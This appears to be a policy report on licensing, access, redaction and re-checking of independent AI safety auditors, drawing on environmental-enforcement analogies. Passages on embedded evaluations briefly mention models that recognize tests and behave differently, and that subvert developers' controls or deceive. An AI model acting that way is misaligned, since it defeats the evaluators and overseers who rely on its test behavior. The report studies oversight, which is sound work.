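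SB 813 sets stricter requirements for the smaller group California will designate as IVOs. Besides meeting the law's tests of independence, an applicant must describe its proposed methods, and the agency must consider the applicant's technical staff. The commission in the earlier version of the bill would have written two standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for companies that went further, according to the same Assembly committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The signed law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, directs the agency to consider standards that others have written and to hold working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the subject, but they will also advise on the qualifications of people who may later audit their employers.

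Under New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, a large developer could hire any verifier until the end of 2028, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 2029, it could use only verifiers that a state office had accredited, and accreditation would require expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The office would have to review its rules every year.

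The table adds Illinois and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois's audit rules.

| Measure | Who admits auditors | What an auditor must show | How it loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency, with criteria due January 2028 | Expertise, methods, independence | Agency procedures, also due January 2028 |
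| California AB 1405 | State register, by January 2029 | Information about itself and a fee | Removal and referral for prosecution |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, since the developer hires directly | Independence and suitable experience | No license to lose |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Independence from the AI industry, sources of funding | Loss of license |
| New York S. 10373 | State office, from January 2029 | Compliance and technical expertise, control of conflicts | Rules due July 2028 |

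The argument for strict entry requirements is that a company, court or legislator who sees a state's designation will assume the state has tested the auditor. But a demanding exam could fail two of the four groups that an assignment lottery needs. New York's phased approach is a reasonable answer, although it leaves the first reports to whoever is available. Illinois has the same gap, with no date set for closing it. Its audits begin in January 2028, the month California's criteria are due and a year before California's register or New York's accreditation would take effect.

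A regulator could narrow the gap by testing how auditors work rather than what they have studied. The planted-error exercise suggested earlier for state offices would work here too, and it requires far less agreement about the science than an exam does.

### What an auditor may see

What a licensed auditor can find depends on its access to the company's records, models and staff. The July FRONTIER Act would let an IVO see unredacted materials "at any time". New York's bill would give the verifier unredacted copies of every document a developer submits or publishes, plus anything else the verifier reasonably needs. The state office would also set the level of access by regulation, so that auditors do not have to negotiate it with each company. Illinois requires access to all necessary materials, and the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

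Until recently, outside testers mostly got brief access to a finished model shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives examples. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the British government's AI security institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, had eight days with versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

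Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that more days with the finished model would not be enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. Many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it. Sampling a river on one announced day has similar limits, although a river cannot recognize a test.

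Two developers agreed this autumn to give outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic gave METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

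OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, whose work it outlines in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, in tests and in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study models' inner workings.

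OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of what it produces. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of a sale that large is a bigger temptation than any audit fee, and a rule against auditors holding shares in their clients would not cover it.

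Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider with an employee's login gives spies one more person to target, and a group that works at two rival developers could accidentally carry secrets between them. A fixed scope also lets a small team finish something in six weeks. But the company should not set that scope, because the most useful finding may lie just outside it. METR's terms at OpenAI partly address this problem, since OpenAI chose the training run but METR sets its own priorities within it.

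### Who may cut or delay the report

In Illinois, the developer receives the audit report first and removes what it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general and the emergency agency get the redacted version. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. The published version must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as secrecy allows. A state official who doubts a redaction would probably have to open an investigation to see the removed text.

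The voluntary agreements show that a company can remove much of an auditor's evidence without blocking its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can make redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

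Anthropic's reason is serious, since a report on how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do it. But outside readers must still take the conclusion on trust. That matters more here because METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo, which Mowshowitz quotes, also allow redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule guards against publishing an employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives the company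 a say over how much its staff can contribute to the report.

All of these rights come from contracts. When METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early this year, the companies could withdraw or redact material. METR sent them its draft as notice and did not ask for approval. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where it noted otherwise, but that its reliance on good relations with the companies had shaped the process. An evaluator that needs companies to invite it back has a motive to be agreeable, even if they don't pay it.

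New York's bill would handle redaction better than Illinois does. The developer would have to keep the full report for five years and let the state office or the attorney general read it on request. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary within sixty days of finishing. The verifier would also have to judge whether the developer's redactions to its other safety documents were legitimate. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a similar proposal Anthropic made in June, under which evaluators would assess whether redactions were appropriate and publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

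The objection to giving a state the full text is that officials may leak it or public-records laws may require its release. New York's bill exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, and an official could read them on the developer's premises. Any delay should also have a limit. It is sensible to allow a few weeks to fix a security hole before an auditor describes it, but an open-ended delay could hold back a warning until after the model's release.

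### How many reports to check again

Massachusetts law requires MassDEP to audit each year at least a fifth of the sites that pay its yearly compliance fee. The agency picks some at random and others because something looks wrong. An audit may cover only the file, or it may include a site visit or a full review of the professional's work. MassDEP then sends the owner a notice of audit findings and can require the owner to correct any violations. Some violations are gaps in the paperwork. Others are substantive, such as too few soil samples to support the conclusion that the land is clean, and these can force an owner to reopen a cleanup. Because the agency picks some sites on suspicion, the share of audits that find a violation will overstate how common violations are.

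New Jersey adopted a similar licensing system in 2009. Its law requires the state to look over every document that licensed professionals submit and sets a lower minimum rate, 10 percent, for in-depth reviews.

These rates can be compared with a short calculation. Suppose a regulator re-checks a share *f* of reports, chosen at random, and a re-check always exposes a false one. A single false report escapes with probability 1 − *f*. If an auditor has filed *k* false reports, all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

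1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 10 percent and *k* at 5, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

| Share re-checked | 1 false report | 5 false reports | 20 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |

Re-checks miss some false reports. If a re-check exposes only half of the false reports it examines, re-checking 10 percent of reports is only as effective as perfectly re-checking 5 percent, and the chance of catching someone who files five false reports falls from 41 to 23 percent. MassDEP can send someone to take another soil sample, but a second opinion about whether a model's safeguards are adequate will miss more false reports than a second soil sample would.

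Deterrence depends on the chance of catching each false report. In the earlier example of an auditor with a $2 million account and a $10 million license, a false report was profitable unless that chance exceeded 20 percent. New Jersey's rate would fall short of that, and Massachusetts' rate would only just reach it. Sampling works on repeat offenders because the regulator has many chances to catch them, and an auditor who has hundreds of clients and lies often will almost certainly lose the license eventually.

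### Thousands of sites and five developers

Suppose a state receives 5,000 cleanup reports a year, 100 of them false. If it re-checks a random tenth, or 500 reports, it should find about ten of the false ones. The chance of finding none is roughly one in 38,000. The state can also estimate that about 2 percent of its reports are false, give or take a little over one percentage point, and track whether that figure rises. It misses about 90 false reports, but each concerns one piece of land, and the professionals who wrote them know that their work could be checked next.

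With five frontier developers each filing one report a year, a regulator that re-checks a tenth of the reports would re-check one every other year. If one developer's report is false every year, the regulator has a 41 percent chance of noticing within five years, and noticing would take ten years on average. By then the company will have replaced its models many times. The sample would also be too small to give a useful error rate, and a report that the regulator skips could concern a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

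With so few reports, the regulator can re-check all of them, which a cleanup program could not afford to do. If a re-check costs a quarter of a $2 million audit, re-checking all five costs $2.5 million a year, about a sixth of CAISI's $15 million.

Sampling is still useful within each report. Suppose an audit report contains 200 verifiable statements, such as that the company ran a given test on a given date, and the auditor invented five of them. A regulator that re-checks 20 statements at random has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. To reach 95 percent, it would have to re-check about 90. It can do better by always re-checking the dozen or so statements that the report's main conclusion depends on and sampling from the rest.

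None of the five measures in the table requires the government to recheck a set share of reports. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to outside scrutiny. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on the IVO market, whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, and how to keep them independent. GAO is outside the Commerce Department, which issues the licenses, so it could also criticize the department. But in reporting on the market, GAO would not be rechecking individual audits, and Congress may ignore its recommendations. GAO could do more by publishing how often each IVO faults its clients, the figure missing from SB 813's yearly filings.

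In one full re-check, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about the risk. METR then published an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and left the original online so that readers could compare the two. METR was checking a company's report, not another auditor's, but a government evaluator could use the same method on either if it had the unredacted text. Under its current law, Illinois would have only a redacted version to re-check.

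### Credits for fuel that nobody made

In the federal renewable-fuel program, EPA made buyers responsible for checking the fuel credits they bought and did not certify individual credits itself. Under laws from 2005 and 2007, refiners and fuel importers must ensure that a set volume of renewable fuel enters the American supply each year. Producers attach numbered credits to each batch of fuel according to its volume, and refiners can buy the credits without buying the fuel. A refiner that used an invalid credit had to replace it and could owe a penalty, even if it had bought the credit in good faith.

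Rodney Hailey's Maryland company, Clean Green Fuel, made no biodiesel, though it claimed to be making it from the used cooking oil of some 2,700 restaurants. Hailey sold more than 35 million credits for about 23 million gallons of nonexistent fuel and took in roughly $9 million. When EPA inspectors visited after a complaint, he could not produce convincing records. In 2013 a federal judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. Two Texas companies, Absolute Fuels and Green Diesel, also sold about 48 million and 60 million invalid credits, respectively.

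Refiners had a strong motive to check their suppliers but still bought the fraudulent credits. Each refiner saw only its own purchases, and a credit looked the same whether or not the plant that supposedly produced the fuel existed. After the scandal, many refiners refused to buy from small producers they didn't know, so honest small firms lost sales too.

In 2014, EPA finished a rule for voluntary quality assurance. An auditor registers with EPA and gets its plan for checking a type of plant approved. It then visits the plant, normally twice a year, and compares the raw material going in with the fuel and credits coming out. A refiner that buys a verified credit has a defense against penalties if the credit turns out to be invalid. For a transitional period, EPA offered two grades of verification, and auditors had to replace bad credits, up to a cap, only under the higher grade. From 2015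 there was a single grade without that duty, which made verification cheaper to sell and gave auditors less to lose from a mistake.

Verification did not end the fraud. Two men used plants in Washington State and Georgia to claim credits for fuel that the plants had never made or had only reprocessed to earn credits again. The auditing firm Genscape had verified tens of millions of these credits. An auditor who measures what leaves one plant will see real fuel, and would have to trace where it came from to notice anything wrong. An AI tester who sees only the finished model is limited in the same way.

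EPA moved to revoke Genscape's right to verify credits and to make it replace the bad ones. In 2023, the agency also tightened its rules for outside reviewers, including the requirements that engineers who inspect plants for registration be independent and prove they visited.

### Suspending an auditor

The Genscape case took years, and meanwhile market participants had to guess which of the other credits the firm had verified were valid. Rules for suspending an auditor need to cover its past reports as well as its future work.

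SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures that consider six kinds of failure, including misrepresentation in an audit report, a conflict of interest, poor record-keeping and a lapse in cybersecurity. It does not specify which of them must lead to suspension. It also does not require IVOs to give the agency their audit reports, so the agency would often depend on someone else to tell it that a report was false. An IVO may redact parts of its yearly filing if it keeps the full version for five years.

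AB 1405 also lets the public report misconduct to the agency. It bars registered auditors from retaliating against employees who report misconduct, which matters because the employees assigned to run tests are the most likely to know if the firm skipped them. The agency can investigate, remove the firm from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The state accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates licensed accountants, who are exempt from some of the rules. The board knows how to discipline accountants, but it may have trouble judging whether one of them tested an AI model properly.

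The final version also dropped a rule against taking a job with an audited company for twelve months after the audit, so the ban now applies only during the audit. A longer ban would make recruiting harder in a field where a few hundred people move between the same organizations, but without one an auditor might hope for a job offer from the company while still auditing it. New York's bill lets its state office impose a waiting period, and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors already include one.

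Automatic suspension for defined offenses keeps auditors from arguing their way out of a penalty and regulators from overlooking offenses under political pressure. Removing one of hundreds of cleanup professionals inconveniences a few landowners, but removing one of four AI auditors may leave two developers without anyone to audit them. A regulator with so few auditors will hesitate to suspend one, much as EPA hesitates to take back a state's whole program. It therefore needs smaller penalties that it would actually use, such as cutting the fee, having a second auditor sit in on the work, or barring the firm from new assignments while it finishes its current ones. An auditor that lies in a report should still lose its license, because nobody could rely on its other reports.

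Suppose a regulator removes an auditor that wrote two reports a year for three years. Redoing all six at $2 million each would cost $12 million. Most of the older models will be out of use, so the regulator might redo only the latest two, for $4 million, and mark the other four as unreliable. The law should settle in advance who pays. Requiring each auditor to carry insurance would cover the cost without charging a developer that did nothing wrong, and the insurer would have its own reasons to ask how carefully the auditor works.

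## Measuring whether enforcement is even

A regulator can test one auditor by rechecking its reports, but EPA oversees about fifty states and also needs to know whether they treat the same conduct alike. Enforcement is even when two identical metal-plating plants, one in Ohio and one in Pennsylvania, face about the same chance that an inspector will visit, notice a violation and penalize it. Where enforcement is uneven, a careless firm benefits from being in a lenient state, and people living nearby get less protection. Nobody can observe those chances directly, so EPA compares the records that states send in.

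### What an overseer compares

EPA's rules for large hazardous waste generators illustrate the usual measures. Large generators are factories, hospitals, laboratories and other sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of acute hazardous waste, EPA's term for the most dangerous kind.

Inspection coverage is the share of regulated sites that inspectors visit in a given period. EPA expects each state to inspect a fifth of its large generators every year, and all of them in five years. The violation rate is the share of inspections in which the inspector records at least one violation.

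According to EPA's *RCRA SRF Metrics, Round 5* (2023), a list of measures for the hazardous waste program, a state has 150 days from the first day of an inspection to decide whether a site is a "significant noncomplier". Such a site has exposed people or the environment to hazardous waste or come close to it, keeps breaking the rules, or has departed substantially from its permit. The state then has until day 360 to take formal action, such as a fine, and should meet that deadline in at least 80 percent of cases.

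Penalties are harder to compare, because a fair fine depends on what the violator gained. EPA's policy is that a fine should exceed what the firm saved by breaking the rules. Suppose one state fines a firm $15,000 for skipping $40,000 of waste treatment, and another fines a firm $8,000 for skipping $2,000 of it. The first state has the higher average penalty, but its violator still came out $25,000 ahead.

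### The State Review Framework

EPA makes these comparisons through the State Review Framework, which it designed with the states' association, ECOS, in 2004. The framework covers the main air, water and hazardous waste programs, including those that EPA runs itself. EPA's *SRF Reviewer's Guide* (2024) describes the current round, which runs to 2028. EPA reviews each program once every five years and usually judges it on a single year of work.

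A review takes about a year. The state first checks its figures in the national database, and EPA then freezes them. The regional office compares the frozen figures with national goals and picks facility files to read, typically 25 to 40. The reviewers check whether the inspection reports contain enough evidence, whether the state drew the right conclusions, and whether it counted the firm's savings from noncompliance when it set a penalty. A state that reaches 85 percent of a goal meets expectations, and one between 71 and 84 percent has a minor problem to fix. At 70 percent or below, EPA must recommend specific corrections with deadlines, and it publishes the results.

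The framework rightly does not grade states on how many violations they find. EPA's *RCRA Metrics Plain Language Guide* (2023) gives the example of a state that finds violations at 15 percent of inspected sites when the national average is 36 percent. The state might have cleaner plants or weaker inspectors, so EPA treats the low rate as a reason to read more files.

But the files can reveal only problems with what the inspector recorded, such as a poorly written report or misjudged evidence. A leaking drum that the inspector walked past won't appear in them.

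The sample is also too small to support precise grades. EPA asks reviewers to choose at least five files in each of eight categories, such as penalties and formal actions. A state that properly documented all five of its sampled penalties meets expectations. With four, it scores 80 percent and drops a grade, and with three, it scores 60 percent and gets the lowest grade, so one misplaced document can change a state's grade.

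GAO's *Clean Water Act Enforcement* (2021) criticized the sampling for a related reason. Reviewers don't select files in a way that gives each one a known chance of being chosen, so they can't estimate the error rate across all of a state's records. GAO recommended proper random sampling and reported that EPA was still working on a method in December 2024.

Timing is another weakness. A state that performs well in the review year can slip in the other four. Regional offices may run a lighter check in those years, but the check is optional and they don't publish the results.

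Yearly coverage figures can mislead as well. A state with 100 large generators that inspects the same 20 every year meets its yearly goal, yet after five years it has never inspected the other 80.

In its April resolution, ECOS encouraged EPA and the states to keep evaluating how well the framework works and to fix the transfer of enforcement data between them.

### Two inspector general reviews, 2011 and 2026

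Seven years after the framework began, the EPA inspector general's *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement* (2011) examined whether EPA had set clear national benchmarks for the states and held its own regional offices to them. According to Jacobs (2011), in *Lax EPA State Oversight Led To 'Weak and Inconsistent' Enforcement*, the report's main conclusions were that state programs often missed national goals and did not always act when they should have. The data also showed that "noncompliance is high and the level of enforcement is low."

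The inspector general recommended a scorecard of state performance, an idea EPA had suggested. In 2013, EPA made consistent enforcement across states a goal, so that residents would get equal protection and firms would compete on equal terms. The 2011 findings provide a baseline for more recent figures.

EPA OIG's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) provides newer evidence on large hazardous waste generators from 2020 through 2024. It includes only sites that produced enough waste to qualify as large generators in both 2021 and 2023, about half of those on the official lists.

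| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large generators | 6,827 | |
| Inspected at least once | 5,499 | 81% of generators |
| Inspections | 8,800 | 1.6 per inspected site |
| Inspections that found a violation | 4,661 | 54% of those with a known result |
| Violations | 23,404 | 5 per inspection that found any |
| Enforcement actions | 5,156 | |
| Formal actions | 861 | 17% of enforcement actions |
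| Formal actions with a penalty | 535 | 62% of formal actions |

Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported that officials found violations at 4,661 of the inspected sites, which would be 85 percent of them. But 4,661 is the number of inspections that found violations, and inspectors visited some sites several times. The share of inspected sites with at least one violation was 68 percent.

The states and EPA made 8,800 visits, more than enough to see every generator once, but missed a fifth of the generators. Repeat visits can make sense, since a plant with violations needs checking again. The sites inspectors missed were also mostly small, and the ones they visited produced about 94 percent of the waste.

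Of the 38 states and territories that had promised to inspect every large generator, 15 did so and another 15 inspected at least 85 percent. Maine inspected only 46 percent. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, because state inspections of these sites fell by 47 percent in its first year. The investigators left out California, whose records lacked some inspections, and did not look into why the states differed.

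Ohio and Pennsylvania show how hard it is to say which state is stricter. They have almost the same number of large generators, 432 and 428, and issued nearly the same number of penalties, 29 and 25. Ohio acted on every violation it recorded and took 63 formal actions, while Pennsylvania acted on 30 percent and took 26. Yet formal actions made up 40 percent of Pennsylvania's enforcement and 15 percent of Ohio's. Pennsylvania's share is higher mainly because it took so few informal actions.

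### Federal and state inspectors compared

EPA OIG also compared the inspections that EPA led with those that states led.

| Measure | EPA-led | State-led |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 682 | 7,771 |
| Found a violation, among those with a known result | 76% | 52% |
| Formal share of enforcement actions | 38% | 14% |
| Median penalty | $18,750 | $11,999 |
| Significant noncompliers dealt with in 360 days | 22% | 74% |

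Federal inspectors report violations more often than state inspectors, and their median penalty is 56 percent higher, but the size of the gap in violations is uncertain. EPA found violations in 76 percent of its inspections that had a final result, 24 percentage points above the states' rate. Across all 682 EPA inspections, including those without a final result, inspectors recorded violations in 413, or 61 percent, so about a fifth must have had no final result. If all of those inspections found no violations, the gap would shrink to 10 points.

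EPA also visits only a small share of the sites in states that run their own programs, and it probably chooses sites that it already suspects. Iowa is a useful check because EPA runs the program there and inspected all 95 large generators. Its median penalty in Iowa was $7,500, well below the median for state-led cases. Iowa is only one state, but EPA's median penalty may be higher elsewhere as much because its cases are more serious as because it is stricter.

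The states dealt with the worst violators much faster than EPA did, and a ranking by speed would put EPA below most of the agencies it oversees.

### Why a longer list of violations can mean better inspection

Inspections of large generators found violations 90 percent of the time in Wisconsin and 35 percent of the time in neighboring Illinois. Either Wisconsin's plants are far more careless or its inspectors notice more, and the records can't show which.

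Suppose State A and State B each have 100 plants, and 40 plants in each are breaking the rules. State A inspects all its plants and catches 90 percent of the violators. State B inspects 50 plants chosen at random and catches half of the violators among them.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants breaking the rules | 40 | 40 |
| Plants inspected | 100 | 50 |
| Violators among them | 40 | 20 |
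| Violators caught | 36 | 10 |
| Violation rate per inspection | 36% | 20% |

The plants are equally bad in both states, but State A's look more than three times as bad by total violators and nearly twice as bad per inspection. Ranking states by violations would reward State B for finding fewer of its violators and tempt State A to do the same. If State A adopted State B's practices, its recorded violators would fall from 36 to 10, a 72 percent drop, even though 40 plants would still be breaking the rules.

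Dividing by the number of inspections corrects for coverage but not for thoroughness. If *v* is the true share of plants breaking the rules and *d* is the share of visited violators that inspectors catch, the recorded rate *r* is

*r* = *v* × *d*

State B's rate of 20 percent could mean that 40 percent of plants break the rules and inspectors catch half of them, or that 20 percent break the rules and inspectors catch them all. The overseer knows this rate, *r*, but needs an independent measurement of *v*, the share of plants that break the rules, to tell which is true.

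EPA could estimate State B's violation rate independently by sending its own inspectors to 50 of the state's plants, chosen at random. If the inspectors miss nothing, they should find about 20 violators in the careless version of State B and about 10 in the clean one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Ten visits would find about four or about two, a difference that could easily be chance. If the 50 visits find 20 violators, *v* is about 40 percent, and EPA can estimate *d* as 20 percent divided by 40 percent, or a half. Existing federal inspections don't provide this check if EPA goes mainly to sites it already suspects.

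### Records that the delegate keeps

Every measure so far depends on data that states enter themselves. Florida's hazardous waste figures show how such data can mislead even when no one is dishonest. EPA OIG reports that Florida dealt on time with 88 percent of its 40 cases of significant noncompliance. Dealing with such a case normally takes a formal action or a referral, yet the same data contain only eight formal actions in Florida, and enforcement of any kind for only 6 percent of violations. Most likely, the database lacks many of Florida's actions or doesn't link them to inspections. Ranking states by the share of violations that led to enforcement would put Florida near the bottom, perhaps because of a recordkeeping gap.

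Such gaps are common. By April 2021, EPA had reviewed the water programs of 17 states in that round of reviews. It found the accuracy and completeness of the data seriously deficient in 12 states, while two met expectations. GAO reported that in the 12 deficient states, between 0 and 66 percent of the sampled files matched the national database. State participation in the yearly data check is voluntary.

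Missing data can also hide a danger to the public. Mississippi has run its own drinking water program since 1977. Jackson's water problems probably began by October 2014, and samples in 2015 exceeded the lead level at which utilities must act. The state took no formal enforcement action and did not report the problems to EPA on time. According to EPA OIG's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), EPA learned how serious the problems were only when it inspected the system in February 2020. The system failed in August 2022, and the governor and the president declared an emergency. Better reports from Mississippi might have led EPA to act sooner, though EPA could have inspected earlier without them.

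### Pollution on days when nobody measures

Delegates and firms can also change their behavior when they know someone is measuring. Eric Zou tested this in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Many American air monitors sample particles only one day in six, on a calendar that EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite measurements of haze, which also cover the other days, to compare the air around these monitors on scheduled and unscheduled days.

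The haze was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. Weekday habits can't explain this, because the six-day monitoring cycle moves through every day of the week. The gap was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the cleaner readings. They need not have done anything illegal, because cities use these warnings to ask people to drive less.

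The average effect in Zou's study is small, and satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, which only roughly matches the air people breathe. The study's design matters more than these limits. An independent instrument, collecting data on days the delegate did not choose, revealed a pattern that no review of the official records could have found. States also know in advance which year in five the State Review Framework will cover.

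The effect was much larger in China. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality, while those officials controlled the monitoring. In the early 2010s, it began replacing their reports with automatic stations that sent readings straight to the national authorities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone and three co-authors, studies this change. Because cities switched on different dates, the paper makes 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation.

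When cities' monitoring changed, reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. Actual pollution would not have jumped in city after city on the day monitoring changed, so the old readings must have been too low. Poorer cities had understated pollution more. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the change, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate figures.

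Automation didn't eliminate cheating. In 2017, a Chinese court jailed officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton into the air inlets of monitors. But blocking a monitor takes physical access and leaves evidence, so it is riskier than writing down a lower number.

### New York City's law on hiring software

One AI law, New York City's Local Law 144, has already had this kind of outside check. It requires the yearly bias audits of hiring software mentioned earlier. Employers must also publish a summary of each audit and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

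In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, published an audit of that enforcement. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies the department had reviewed.

| | City department | State auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reviewed | 32 | The same 32 |
| Problems found | 1 | At least 17 |

The auditors called their 17 findings instances of potential noncompliance, so they are not proven violations and may involve fewer than 17 companies. Even so, the gap between their count and the department's is too wide for borderline cases to explain. Judged by the department's figures alone, New York would have appeared to be among the country's most compliant cities on hiring software.

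The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so complaints would probably be rare even if violations were common. The auditors found that three quarters of their test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, did not reach the department properly. The number of complaints therefore depended on how well the helpline worked as much as on whether employers complied.

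For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a published audit might therefore be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no tool. An inspector can calculate the compliance rate only after determining which employers the law covers.

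### Differences that fit local need

States can enforce fairly without enforcing identically. EPA's inspection strategies allow for local priorities (ECOS 2022), and a state may ask EPA to approve an alternative plan that moves inspectors from large waste generators to other sites. Fifteen states followed such a plan for at least one year between 2020 and 2024. On average, they inspected 65 percent of their large generators, but the sites they inspected produced 93 percent of the waste.

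Texas's inspection coverage was better for residents than Kansas's, even though Kansas inspected a much larger share of its sites. Texas inspected only 55 percent of its sites, slightly more than its plan required, but those sites produced about 99 percent of its hazardous waste. Kansas inspected 82 percent but missed its largest generator, and the sites it inspected produced 8 percent of its ordinary hazardous waste.

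A difference in enforcement is easier to defend if the state explained it in advance, the overseer approved it, and it directs effort to where the harm is greatest. Different consequences for the same conduct, with no reason given, are harder to defend. Texas does worse by this standard. The median violator had five violations in both Texas and South Carolina. South Carolina inspected 166 large generators, made 35 findings of significant noncompliance and issued 50 penalties. Texas inspected 307, made one such finding and issued five penalties.

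Texas's violations may have been milder, since a count of violations doesn't reflect how dangerous they were. Its officials may also classify the same violation more leniently because of tight budgets, political pressure or habit. EPA could find out by taking 50 files from each state, removing the state names and having one team classify them all. If the team rated the two sets about equally serious, the gap in penalties would be unjustified. This would cost much less than reinspecting the plants, but it would miss whatever the inspectors failed to record.

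### AI measures that states could compare

Some AI measures are ready for comparison now because they depend on dates and documents. Others would repeat the mistake of ranking by violations.

| Measure | Comparable now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between a developer learning of an incident and reporting it | Yes | The report and company records give both times |
| Share of required audits and risk summaries that arrive on time | Yes | The state can count them |
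| Days until the state asks its first question about a filing | Yes | The date is on the letter |
| Share of rechecked audit statements that prove false | If states use one method | Each state must choose statements at random |
| Share of employers that publish a bias audit | Only with a shared list of covered employers | Employers now decide whether the law applies |
| Number of incidents | No | More reports may mean better detection |
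| Size of fines | No | There are too few cases, and nobody has estimated what violators gained |
| Whether a model's safeguards are adequate | No | Experts have no common test |

States should compare how many hours developers take to report, since deadlines differ between states. A developer that reports after ten days is on time in California and a week late in Illinois, so comparing the share of reports that met the deadline would make the same companies look better behaved in California. The difference in deadlines is legitimate, because each legislature chose its own openly, but it would be unjustified for one state to ignore late reports that another would punish under the same rule.

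In one respect, uneven enforcement is easier to detect for frontier AI than for hazardous waste. Wisconsin and Illinois inspect different waste plants, so their true violation rates may differ, but California and Illinois will receive reports about the same few AI companies. If a developer reports four incidents to Illinois and one to California over the same six months, the gap can't come from a difference in the underlying events. Either the two laws define an incident differently or the developer left something out of its reports to California. The two offices could find such gaps by comparing lists every quarter, as long as the law lets them share confidential reports.

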